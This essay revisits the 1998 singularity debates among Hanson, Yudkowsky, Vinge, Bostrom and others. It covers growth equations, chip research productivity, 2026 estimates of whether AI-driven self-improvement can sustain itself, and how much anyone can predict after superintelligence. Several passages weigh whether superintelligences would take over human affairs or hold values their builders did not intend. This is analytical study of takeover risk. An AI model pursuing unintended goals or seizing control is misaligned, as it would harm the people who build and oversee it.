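where A is the yearly return on the worst project anyone undertakes, including benefits to other people. The savers' discount rate ρ is 3 per cent and population growth n is 1.4 per cent. Investors keep a share i of the return, which he put at a half, and s is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. For 1995 he estimated s at 0.34, which gives a return of 10 per cent. If s rose to 0.45, the worst project would have to return 32 per cent, and consumption per person would grow by 13 per cent a year. At 0.49 the figures are 160 and 77 per cent.

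Growth therefore explodes as s approaches i. Hanson estimated that the ratio of s to i had risen from 50 per cent in 1905 to 68 per cent in 1995. At that pace, the ratio would take another 160 years to reach 100 per cent, and he gave a date near 2150.

To bring that date forward, a single invention would have to improve the worst investment in the world as well as the best ones, and bottlenecks make this difficult. Hanson wrote that if power stations could produce electricity for nothing, the short-term effect on the economy would be minor, since most of what consumers pay is for delivery. Cheap computers help less than they might while it remains slow and expensive to train people who understand both computers and the business that wants to use them.

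The date deserves little weight because Hanson calculated the savings shares from the model instead of measuring them, and he admitted that his value for i was somewhat arbitrary. The conditions are more useful because they show what an optimist would have to prove. A machine that could do any job would come close to meeting them, since nearly every project pays for labour. It might also alter the supply of savings, because Hanson derived human impatience from evolution, and machines that owned capital might be willing to wait much longer. In his replies to the symposium, Vinge remarked that anyone arguing from economic returns would have to consider "just who (or what)" was receiving them.

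### The exchange of 18 September

Hanson found two possible readings of Yudkowsky's series. In both, the time computer hardware takes to double falls in proportion to the computing power behind the work. The readings differ over whether that power includes all of humanity's thinking or only the thinking that goes into hardware research.

The first reading fits history poorly. The human population grew for thousands of years without improving computer hardware. It had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shrunk to match. Hanson also wondered why the sum should exclude animal brains.

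Hanson also thought the second reading, a claim about researchers, was wrong. The number of people in hardware research had increased greatly over half a century without a proportional fall in doubling times. He doubted that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers in 1999 would halve the doubling time. But he didn't have the figures, and asked whether anyone on the list did.

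Yudkowsky withdrew the series as a forecast but defended the principle of positive feedback. Once technology can improve intelligence, he wrote, the rate of progress depends on "how far you've already gone". He added that positive feedback speeds things up and drives them to extremes, as anyone who had worked with it would say, from biologists studying sexual selection to companies marketing rival standards.

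This is true but doesn't answer Hanson. A savings account also grows faster the more money it holds, but it doesn't explode. An explosion requires feedback strong enough to keep shortening the doubling time, and Yudkowsky gave no measure of the feedback's strength.

Sullivan expected the existing feedback between chips and their designers to stay exponential. He added the same day that comparing all human thought with all computing power was misleading, because most human thought goes into things like seeing, talking and office politics. He wanted to compare the thought an Intel engineer could give to a design with the power of the chips on the engineer's desk. In his rough model, a designer thinks up possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. Designers had already moved much of the remembering to paper and were moving the evaluation to computers. The next step would be to automate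 thinking up possibilities.

### One exponent

Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, had suggested in his comment that people should model the process. They could assume some relation between a mind's resources and the difficulty of improving it, then calculate what follows. He added the usual warning about garbage in and garbage out. The simplest such model is

dI/dt = kIᵖ

where I is the ability to make improvements, k sets the initial pace, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If I starts at 1, the solution is

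I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

for any p except 1, and I = e^(kt) when p is exactly 1. Below p = 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above it, I becomes infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years.

The table uses k = 0.35 a year. With p = 1, this gives a doubling about every two years, the pace usually given for Moore's law.

| p | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
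| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 74 (infinite after 28.6 years) |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 64 | Already infinite, after 5.7 years |

Yudkowsky's series has a p of 2, as does Hanson's engineer when the task never gets harder. Sullivan's exponential has a p of 1. The equation can also include Hanson's objection. If the thought needed for each 1 per cent improvement grows in proportion to I^q, then p = 2 − q, and a q of 1 means that tasks get harder exactly as fast as designers get smarter. Yudkowsky assumed that q was zero, but a higher q still allows an explosion as long as it stays below 1.

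The first column shows why the argument was so hard to settle. After two years, an observer could barely distinguish growth that will eventually run away from growth that will gradually slow down. Even after five years, the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 are close enough for measurement error to hide the difference.

The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Using the square of I moves p closer to 1, but not past it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line, which has a p of 0. There was no agreed scale for intelligence in 1998, so people couldn't have agreed on a value for p even with better data.

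### The models people built

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected about a dozen mathematical models and found nine meanings of "singularity". Few people, if any, believed in the meaning that involves infinite progress. Sandberg still considered models that predict it useful, because an infinity marks the point where the equation stops describing the world and something it left out takes over.

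Some economists had rejected models because they led to infinity. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen studied the same equation for the growth of knowledge. They ruled out p above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a future date, and p below 1 because it would have begun from nothing at a definite date in the past. Only exponential growth remained. Sandberg objected that a simple model need not hold for all time. Their argument excludes eternal growth with p = 1.5, but not twenty years of it, which would be enough to matter.

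In Solomonoff's 1985 model, the feedback comes from a research community. People spend a fixed sum each year on machines that can do computer science, and computing power per dollar doubles faster as the community grows. In Sandberg's worked example, the community's size becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the spending, this still takes only about 21 years.

Moravec tried to formalise Vinge's argument. He first assumed that knowledge speeds up computers exponentially and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, which leads to infinity very abruptly. When he weakened the link between knowledge and speed, the model still often reached infinity. Kurzweil answered that he could see no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow as its own size raised to a power above 1. He said the Internet's value to him rose only with the logarithm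 of its number of users. If growth follows X log X, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but nothing becomes infinite. For practical purposes, that would still be runaway growth. Sandberg noticed that Kurzweil's model assumed computing resources grew on a fixed schedule, independently of knowledge. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, the model would again reach infinity.

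The same survey shows that Hanson did not reject fast growth in general. In another 1998 paper, he modelled an economy where machines can replace human workers, and its output doubled in months instead of years. He also fitted the history of world output to a sequence of eras, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. A decade later, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he suggested that another change on that scale would speed up growth between 60 and 250 times, so that the economy would double every week to month, though dividing his fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, repeats the case against explosions that begin in one place, which is that even a spectacular improvement to one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little.

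So Hanson could accept an explosion in the number of workers while rejecting one driven by a single mind's rising intelligence. Long-run history gives him some support. Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg also covers, assumes that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Population then grows with a p of 2, as it roughly did for most of history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found the same acceleration in world output over 10,000 years, but constant growth in output per person in the leading economies over the past 150. He attributes this to richer parents no longer having more children, which meant that extra output no longer produced extra people. If output could buy machines that think, more output would again lead to more ideas, and more ideas to more output.

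This is probably the best historical argument for a p above 1, but it doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent. Sandberg concluded that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that cheap copying of minds would probably do so. He also noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur.

### What each doubling of a chip costs

The figures Hanson had asked for were published about two decades later. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and research productivity falling in almost every industry they examined. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper,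 reported that semiconductor research productivity was falling by 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves it about every ten years.

A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year, and research effort had to grow by 6.8 per cent a year to sustain it. If twice the effort produces twice the progress, then p is roughly 1 − 0.068/0.35, or about 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, chips would have improved about 14-fold in ten years instead of 33-fold. If researchers get in each other's way, so that twice the effort produces less than twice the progress, p is somewhat closer to 1.

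Hanson was therefore right about Moore's law, and by a wider margin than he could show in 1998. The estimate is also a reply to Sullivan, because it already includes any help engineers got from the previous generation of chips. The chips did help, but growth stayed exponential only because companies kept hiring.

Machines doing the research could push the exponent p above 1, because the estimate of 0.8 assumes a fixed research effort. If chips did all the research themselves, effort would rise in proportion to their power and add 1 to the exponent, giving 1.8. If they could supply only the thinking, the exponent would depend on what else research needs. If thinking counts for half of the effort and can partly make up for a shortage of laboratories and test equipment, a common economic formula adds 0.5, giving 1.3. But if every idea needs its own run in a chip factory, extra thinking soon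 adds nothing. Historical data can't show which case is right, because no chip company has ever had machines that could replace its engineers.

### AI that works on AI

Software needs fewer factories, and AI companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether this loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They asked how much faster algorithms improve when existing algorithms are 1 per cent better, while the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. This figure is equivalent to p, and in their analysis it must also exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

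Their calculation multiplies three numbers, one of which is the return to research. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year while research effort triples, which gives a return of 1. Chip research has had a much better return, with chips gaining about 5 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra effort on the figures above. Another number is the effect of better algorithms on ability, which they put at about 6.5 as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests.

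Nobody knows the second number, how much a more capable model adds to research. For the product of all three to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

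Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of decisions about AI research, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

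Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of these researchers, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Lines of code are also a poor measure, because a program can produce many lines without producing a better idea. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a programmer who works four times as fast doesn't make a laboratory four times as productive.

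Even taken at face value, the fourfold gain is too small. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers almost no help, so a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The next table repeats this calculation for the other figures, assuming that research effort rises by the full gain in the first column.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Strength of the loop (1 needed) |
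|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.56 |
| 8 times | 0.84 |
| About 12 times | 1 |

The result is less certain than the table suggests. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms covers only the first stage of training, and estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. Using 10 instead of 3 roughly doubles the return to research, and a true fourfold gain would put the loop at about 1.2. The result could also be too high. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of it achieves less. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1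 to GPT-2 did.

A feedback loop that passed 1 might later fall back below it. Suppose that running a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one. Once AI makes that process free, the model costs half as much to run, and the gains stop. Other algorithms also have limits, since a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Some improvements to algorithms may work only on larger models, so progress could stall without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think AI research is very likely to have them. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, than in everything the economy needs.

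*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses the question with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease or the one implied by Turing's atomic pile. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, each small improvement has larger effects in later generations of AI. The number doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability, and it can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more computers. The recent speed of AI development is therefore poor evidence for either side.

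### What would settle it

An AI company could measure most of what is missing. It could randomly assign equally staffed research teams with equal computing budgets to its newest model or the one before, and record how far each team cut the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability. That would give the gain from each point on the index. To turn the gain into a value of p, the company would also need to know how fast its algorithms were improving and how much it spent on people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures. They found no public data on spending for AI researchers. As a cheaper first step, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

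The measurements would have to stay above 1 through several generations of models and several kinds of algorithm, because a growth spurt could produce a single good result. They would also have to include the expensive experiments, because a test that covered only programming would miss the bottleneck Hanson would look for first.

A long shortage of chips or electricity would test the loop more directly. If an AI company's staff and computing power stopped growing but its algorithms still improved at an increasing percentage rate, p would be above 1. If the rate fell, the earlier growth would have depended on adding people and computers, as Moore's law did.

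## What could be said about the world afterwards

Vinge held that nobody could say where a takeoff would lead, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky could leave aside when arguing about its speed. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and elsewhere he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable". Clemmensen agreed, and considered it illogical even to predict the date more than a decade ahead. In his replies to the 1998 symposium, Vinge said that the commentators had criticised his claim of unknowability more often than any other.

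### The goldfish argument

Vinge compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. He never set out the argument in steps, but it needs four premises:

- After the Singularity, minds far more intelligent than ours will decide what happens.
- Nobody can predict what a mind will do without understanding how it thinks.
- No mind can understand another that is far more intelligent than itself.
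- The new minds will be as far above us as we are above goldfish.

If all four are true, people today can't predict what comes afterwards. At least one of Vinge's critics questioned each of them.

Vinge expected such a large gap because posthumans might link their minds at high bandwidth, copy parts of themselves and merge the copies. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and each person has one mind that stays in one body. Vinge thought that even good and evil might lose their meaning without "isolated, immutable minds".

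Vinge described one such world in a 1996 essay attached to his replies. Billions of computers, many of them superhuman, join together to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller minds, some no larger than a person's. Losing a competition there doesn't mean dying. Vinge's model was bacteria, which pass genes between species, so that a useful gene can outlast the cell it came from. He called the essay one "possible flavor of unknowability", but it is a fairly detailed account of something he considered unknowable. Hanson had noticed the same inconsistency, since Vinge admitted he liked to think about what things would be like afterwards.

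### Three claims under one word

Bostrom complained in his comment for the symposium that people used "the singularity" for three claims, which he called Verticality (technological progress will become extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody will create superintelligence), and Unpredictability (people know little about the world afterwards and can't know more). If only Unpredictability turned out to be false, he asked, would there have been no singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about its nature? He considered this a purely verbal question, but wanted it settled so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

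One of these claims can be true without another. Nobody in Mexico in 1518 could have predicted that the Aztec capital would fall within three years, although the Spaniards who conquered it were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. More's surge would produce superintelligence without Verticality.

Sandberg divided the subject differently, into three versions based on what happens to people, to the growth curve and to forecasters. Broderick summarised them in his own comment for the symposium. The last column of the table adds what each version would mean for forecasters.

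| Version | What happens | Consequence for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Transcension | People turn into something more than human | Outsiders may not understand the result, though the people who change might |
| Inflexion point | Progress passes its fastest rate and begins to slow | Prediction should eventually become easier |
| Prediction horizon | Events become too strange for us to predict or understand much | The limit lies in our knowledge, and the world itself may change smoothly |

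Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous version of the singularity because it overwhelmed people, and discussions ended with the remark that nobody could predict anything, much as religious discussions end with appeals to the will of God. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world afterwards, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied only that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that, if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

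Bostrom pointed out that if Unpredictability were true, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. That would be a serious consequence, but it isn't evidence that Unpredictability is false.

### What a butterfly knows about people

Finney questioned whether prediction requires understanding. In 1996, he had written that nobody could really know whether people would have more meaningful lives after the Singularity. By 1998, he thought the popular comparison between humans and insects supported a more hopeful conclusion.

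In one of the posts that he and his colleagues preserve, Finney argued that an insect probably understands nothing at all, so it is more useful to ask whether its instincts work. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals, including people. Since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies, the instinct to avoid them is sound as far as it goes. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better, thriving alongside humans. Finney concluded that we might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the rest.

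This is a good answer to anyone who says we could predict nothing. But the butterfly's instincts about large animals evolved over millions of years, and they don't help when people do something new. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco and died out in the early 1940s, after the city had spread over most of the dunes. Avoiding large animals was still useful, but it couldn't stop people from building streets and houses. We might likewise predict a good deal about superintelligences and miss the one thing that kills us.

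### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Hanson rejected the idea of a ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand the ones above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, so they wouldn't understand even a very stupid human, but humans are already general thinkers. Superhuman minds might use concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that they couldn't explain those concepts to us, or that we couldn't develop them ourselves. He also noted that groups understand things that no single member does.

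Chess has since provided a small test. Researchers at Google DeepMind extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those ideas. This supports Hanson, but the researchers had kept only ideas that another program could learn, and chess is a small domain with fixed rules. Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's play depends on ideas that are harder to teach.

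Sullivan gave a more mathematical version of the argument in an essay first written for the list in reply to Yudkowsky. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan thought that many people can act as universal computers. He imagined a "Power", a being to whom every theorem humans have proved is as obvious as counting is to us. It would explore mathematics from a much better starting point, but a broad-minded human with enough time could still follow it. He compared this difference to the one between computers with 16 megabytes and 4 kilobytes of memory. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence for such a difference between humans and anything more intelligent.

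If the new minds are computers, Sullivan is right that none of their thoughts would be closed to us in principle, but working through them could take far too long. Suppose a mind performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Hanson's figure for a brain, and a person with a pencil works through one operation a second. The person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the mind's thought. Even then, she might not understand it, because a person can follow every rule of a calculation without learning what it is about. Sullivan's argument therefore refutes the goldfish comparison, but it does not show that anyone could understand a superintelligence in time to predict what it will do.

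Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively towards unknowability, partly because of an analogy with distributed computer systems, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's. An enormous unconscious system would gather and compare information and pass the results to the conscious part, so the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

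Sullivan thought that something like Vinge's creature already existed. He wrote that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a chief executive makes decisions based on more work than any one person could do. The comparison makes the creature easier to imagine but not much easier to predict, because the reasons for its decisions would still come from the part of it that nobody can follow.

### Limits on any mind

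Michael Nielsen began by asking what "unpredictable" means. In his view, people can make a useful prediction whenever they have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence gave Clinton a much better chance. By that standard, even ruling something out is progress, and physics and mathematics rule out some things for every mind, however intelligent:

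- Under Einstein's special relativity, signals faster than light would allow messages into the past, which is one reason to think such signals impossible.
- No machine can copy an unknown quantum state.
- No algorithm can classify all topological spaces, which are roughly shapes considered without regard to stretching or bending.
- No computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

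That last problem is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. If each gate has a 300-bit label, the circuit can have about 10⁹⁰ gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen overstated the result when he wrote that there was a proof for quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Mathematicians have proved it for ordinary computers that don't use random numbers, and most expect it to hold for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved that.

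Nielsen's best example is the rule that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Two groups of researchers discovered it in 1982 using physics that had been available since the 1920s. So people who already have the right theory may not know everything it rules out, and they can learn more about a superintelligence's limits before one appears.

In his later survey, Sandberg applied the same kind of reasoning to growth. Nothing can expand faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach in t years is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. This volume grows eightfold between years 1,000 and 2,000, while an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would grow about 7 trillion times, so exponential growth in anything that needs matter or energy must eventually end. Knowledge and other non-physical goods are harder to bound. Physics limits how much information can fit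 into a given space, but the limit for a one-kilogram object one metre across is around 10⁴³ bits, which is so high that it rules out little besides infinite memory.

Limits of this kind, such as a superintelligence being unable to travel faster than light, refute "completely unknowable" if it is taken literally. But they leave out most of what people want to know, including whether the superintelligence will let them live. Nielsen conceded that the limits were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

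Nielsen also doubted that superintelligences would take over human affairs. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that humans and bacteria each have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Machines might want some niche that people hardly use. Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he worried about "second and third rate superhumans" who would remain in our part of the world.

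### What the builders want

Bostrom went further and proposed to predict what a superintelligence would want. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would then allow it to reshape the world to suit those values, so a forecaster needs to know what the most influential people will value when they build it. Bostrom called the state of the world that contains as much of a given value as possible an "attractor". Under his "track hypothesis", history would settle onto a path leading to one of a fairly small number of attractors.

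A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, because she would have to play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose, because she knows the program is very good at finding winning moves. This is the strongest objection to the goldfish argument, since it shows that someone can forecast a result without understanding the thinking that produces it.

Bostrom admitted that even a forecaster who knew the dominant value might be unable to work out how to arrange matter to maximize it, or to imagine living in the resulting world. Contrary to what Yudkowsky believed in 1998, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values and keep them, unless by "a serious mistake" they created one with values they hadn't intended.

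The exception is larger than Bostrom suggested. Chess programmers can specify exactly what counts as winning, but people who train a neural network can't infer its values from their own intentions. Builders may also disagree, and several superintelligences may appear. Bostrom thought economics could predict some of how competing superintelligences would behave, though he suspected there might be only one. His argument gives people a good reason to care who builds a superintelligence and how, but its forecasts are reliable only to the extent that builders control what they build.

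His forecast about space depends less on anyone's values. He expected colonisation to spread outward from Earth in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A superintelligence could use more matter and energy whether it wanted park benches or happy people. Some minds might prefer to stay compact, since one that ran a million times faster than ours would experience more than eight million years waiting for a reply from the nearest star. But a single expanding civilisation would make the forecast true.

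The apparent emptiness of the sky is evidence that superintelligences either do not usually expand or are extremely rare. At half the speed of light, colonists could cross the Galaxy in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of its age, so older superintelligences ought to have reached us already. Vinge had once suggested that alien superhumans exist but are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this because he thought their expansion would be predictable. By 1998 Vinge himself thought the silence was better evidence that intelligent species destroy themselves.

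### A test for forecasts, and some guesses

Yudkowsky proposed a strict test in his comment for the symposium. Anyone arguing about life after the Singularity should be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions. People usually fill the gaps in a forecast with what is normal for them, and he traced those norms to evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortals. He thought none of these would survive. Bostrom (1998) observed in *WHAT IS TRANSHUMANISM?* that traditional futurology and nearly all politics treat the human condition as basically constant, an assumption that transhumanists reject.

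The test is useful for finding hidden assumptions, and Bostrom's appeal to economics might well fail it. But Yudkowsky did not always apply it himself. In the "educated guesses" he published the same year, he listed reasons superintelligences might leave humanity alone or preserve some of it, and gave a rough estimate for each.

| Possibility | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligences escape from our universe and leave it to us | Moderate probability |
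| They become certain that no goal has any value, and stop | Moderate probability |
| Under a pact among civilisations, they give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that made them | Low probability |
| They keep people's old personalities running as an archive | Low probability |
| Our world is a simulation, and its makers may not permit a Singularity | Slightly plausible |

These count as predictions by Nielsen's standard, because Yudkowsky thought some more likely than others, but he had almost no evidence for his estimates. No known physics would allow an escape from the universe, and the pact relies on game theory, which he had just said would not survive. The list supports Vinge's case more than Nielsen's, since it shows that a clever person quickly ran out of evidence.

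### A wall or a horizon

On 16 September 1998, Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the wall would recede as people approached it. He expected progress to make people more intelligent and so able to see further ahead. The singularity would therefore always be in the future. People who fell several generations of software behind might find the leaders incomprehensible, but many people in 1998 already found the internet incomprehensible.

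In 1996, Finney had instead expected the "comprehension horizon" to move closer as progress sped up, pointing out that people from a few thousand years ago would find most of our activities baffling. The two views differ only in how much change they assume people can grasp. Suppose people can imagine the results of fifty years of progress at its present speed. If progress becomes ten times faster, they can see only five years ahead, as Finney expected. If enhancement also lets them grasp ten times as much change, they can see fifty years ahead again, as Lorrey expected, though people who aren't enhanced can still see only five.

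Vinge replied on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon instead of a singularity, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people had crossed earlier technological horizons by relying on the flexibility of the human mind, whereas this change would probably be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. In a sense a child includes the embryo it grew from, but Vinge didn't think "horizon" was a good word for so large a change. He expected something similar if the temporary, shifting processes in computer networks ever became as capable as people.

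Lorrey's view is right for people whose minds keep up with progress, but it is not reassuring about a hard takeoff driven by machines, because nobody's mind would keep up. Vinge's point about identity is a good reason to doubt that "we" would cross the horizon, but it has little to do with whether anyone could predict what lies beyond it.

At the start of the list discussion, Hanson had accepted the milder claim in Vinge's restated definition, that later progress would be harder to understand. He argued that the central disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree, he wrote, that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge suggested that this much change might take only a few years. Vinge's claim about what we can know therefore depends partly on his claim about speed, because if the change takes centuries,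 each generation needs to understand only the next few steps.

### What to do first and what to leave until later

The wall also mattered to people deciding how to spend their lives. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, described the singularity as the place where the future "starts to go completely opaque", and recalled Vinge suggesting that someone might look west afterwards and see a mountain range they didn't remember. In his symposium comment, Broderick argued that people who put off thinking about the Spike because it seemed frightening or silly would lose their chance to influence what happened. Most novelists kept writing despite the wall, and Broderick (2012) observed that they could at least tell stories about the period leading up to the singularity.

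For most of the circle's aims, people wanted to achieve one part before the singularity and were content to leave another until afterwards.

| Aim | Reason to work on it beforehand | What could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | To live long enough to see the singularity | Lives of a million years or more |
| Cryonics, the freezing of people after death | To preserve those who die too early | Reviving or uploading them |
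| Space settlement | To survive a war or another disaster on Earth | Colonising the Galaxy |
| Interstellar travel | Hardly any, if the singularity is near | Nearly all of it |

Interstellar travel is the clearest case for waiting. A probe launched in 2000 at 1 per cent of the speed of light would reach the nearest star around 2424. If a superintelligence launched one in 2050 at half the speed of light, it would arrive in 2058. Benford warned that even those who passed through the singularity would not fly faster than light, but overtaking the earlier probe would not require it. An early launch makes sense only for someone who thinks the singularity may never happen. Vinge later advised settling space because of the same doubt. Yudkowsky wanted space stations as a refuge from nanotechnological war before any superintelligence existed.

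The value of life extension depended on when the singularity would come. An American who was 40 in 1998 could expect to live until about 2037. She would be 72 in 2030, Vinge's latest date, and would probably live that long without help. She would be 92 in 2050, Broderick's date, so a few extra years of health could determine whether she saw it. In 2150, when Hanson's model predicted explosive growth, she would be 192, and being frozen would be her only realistic hope of reaching it.

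Life extension also makes the future hard to predict, because people might change as they live longer. Vinge could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but thought that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become "something greater". He didn't object, but the person who had wanted to live for ever might not be recognisable at the end. Broderick expected something more familiar: ordinary people would use their endless time to learn the piano, take up mathematics and follow the progress of science. That future is attractive, but it assumes that people will keep roughly their present tastes, which is the kind of default Yudkowsky warned about.

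Cryonics depends most directly on knowing something about the world afterwards. Leitl's plan to freeze brains now and scan them later requires somebody in the future to be able and willing to scan them. If nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, nobody can give a reason why superintelligences would revive frozen humans instead of ignoring them or using their atoms. People who paid to have themselves frozen were therefore betting that the future would contain either people like themselves or minds that cared about them.

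Bostrom's argument offers a way to improve that bet, because whoever builds the first superintelligence may be able to make it care. They would have to do this from the start, since he expected a superintelligence to keep its most fundamental values. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly argues that people can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will intend, and that it will probably be too late to react once such beings exist. In 1998, however, Bostrom had no method for choosing the right values or putting them into a machine.
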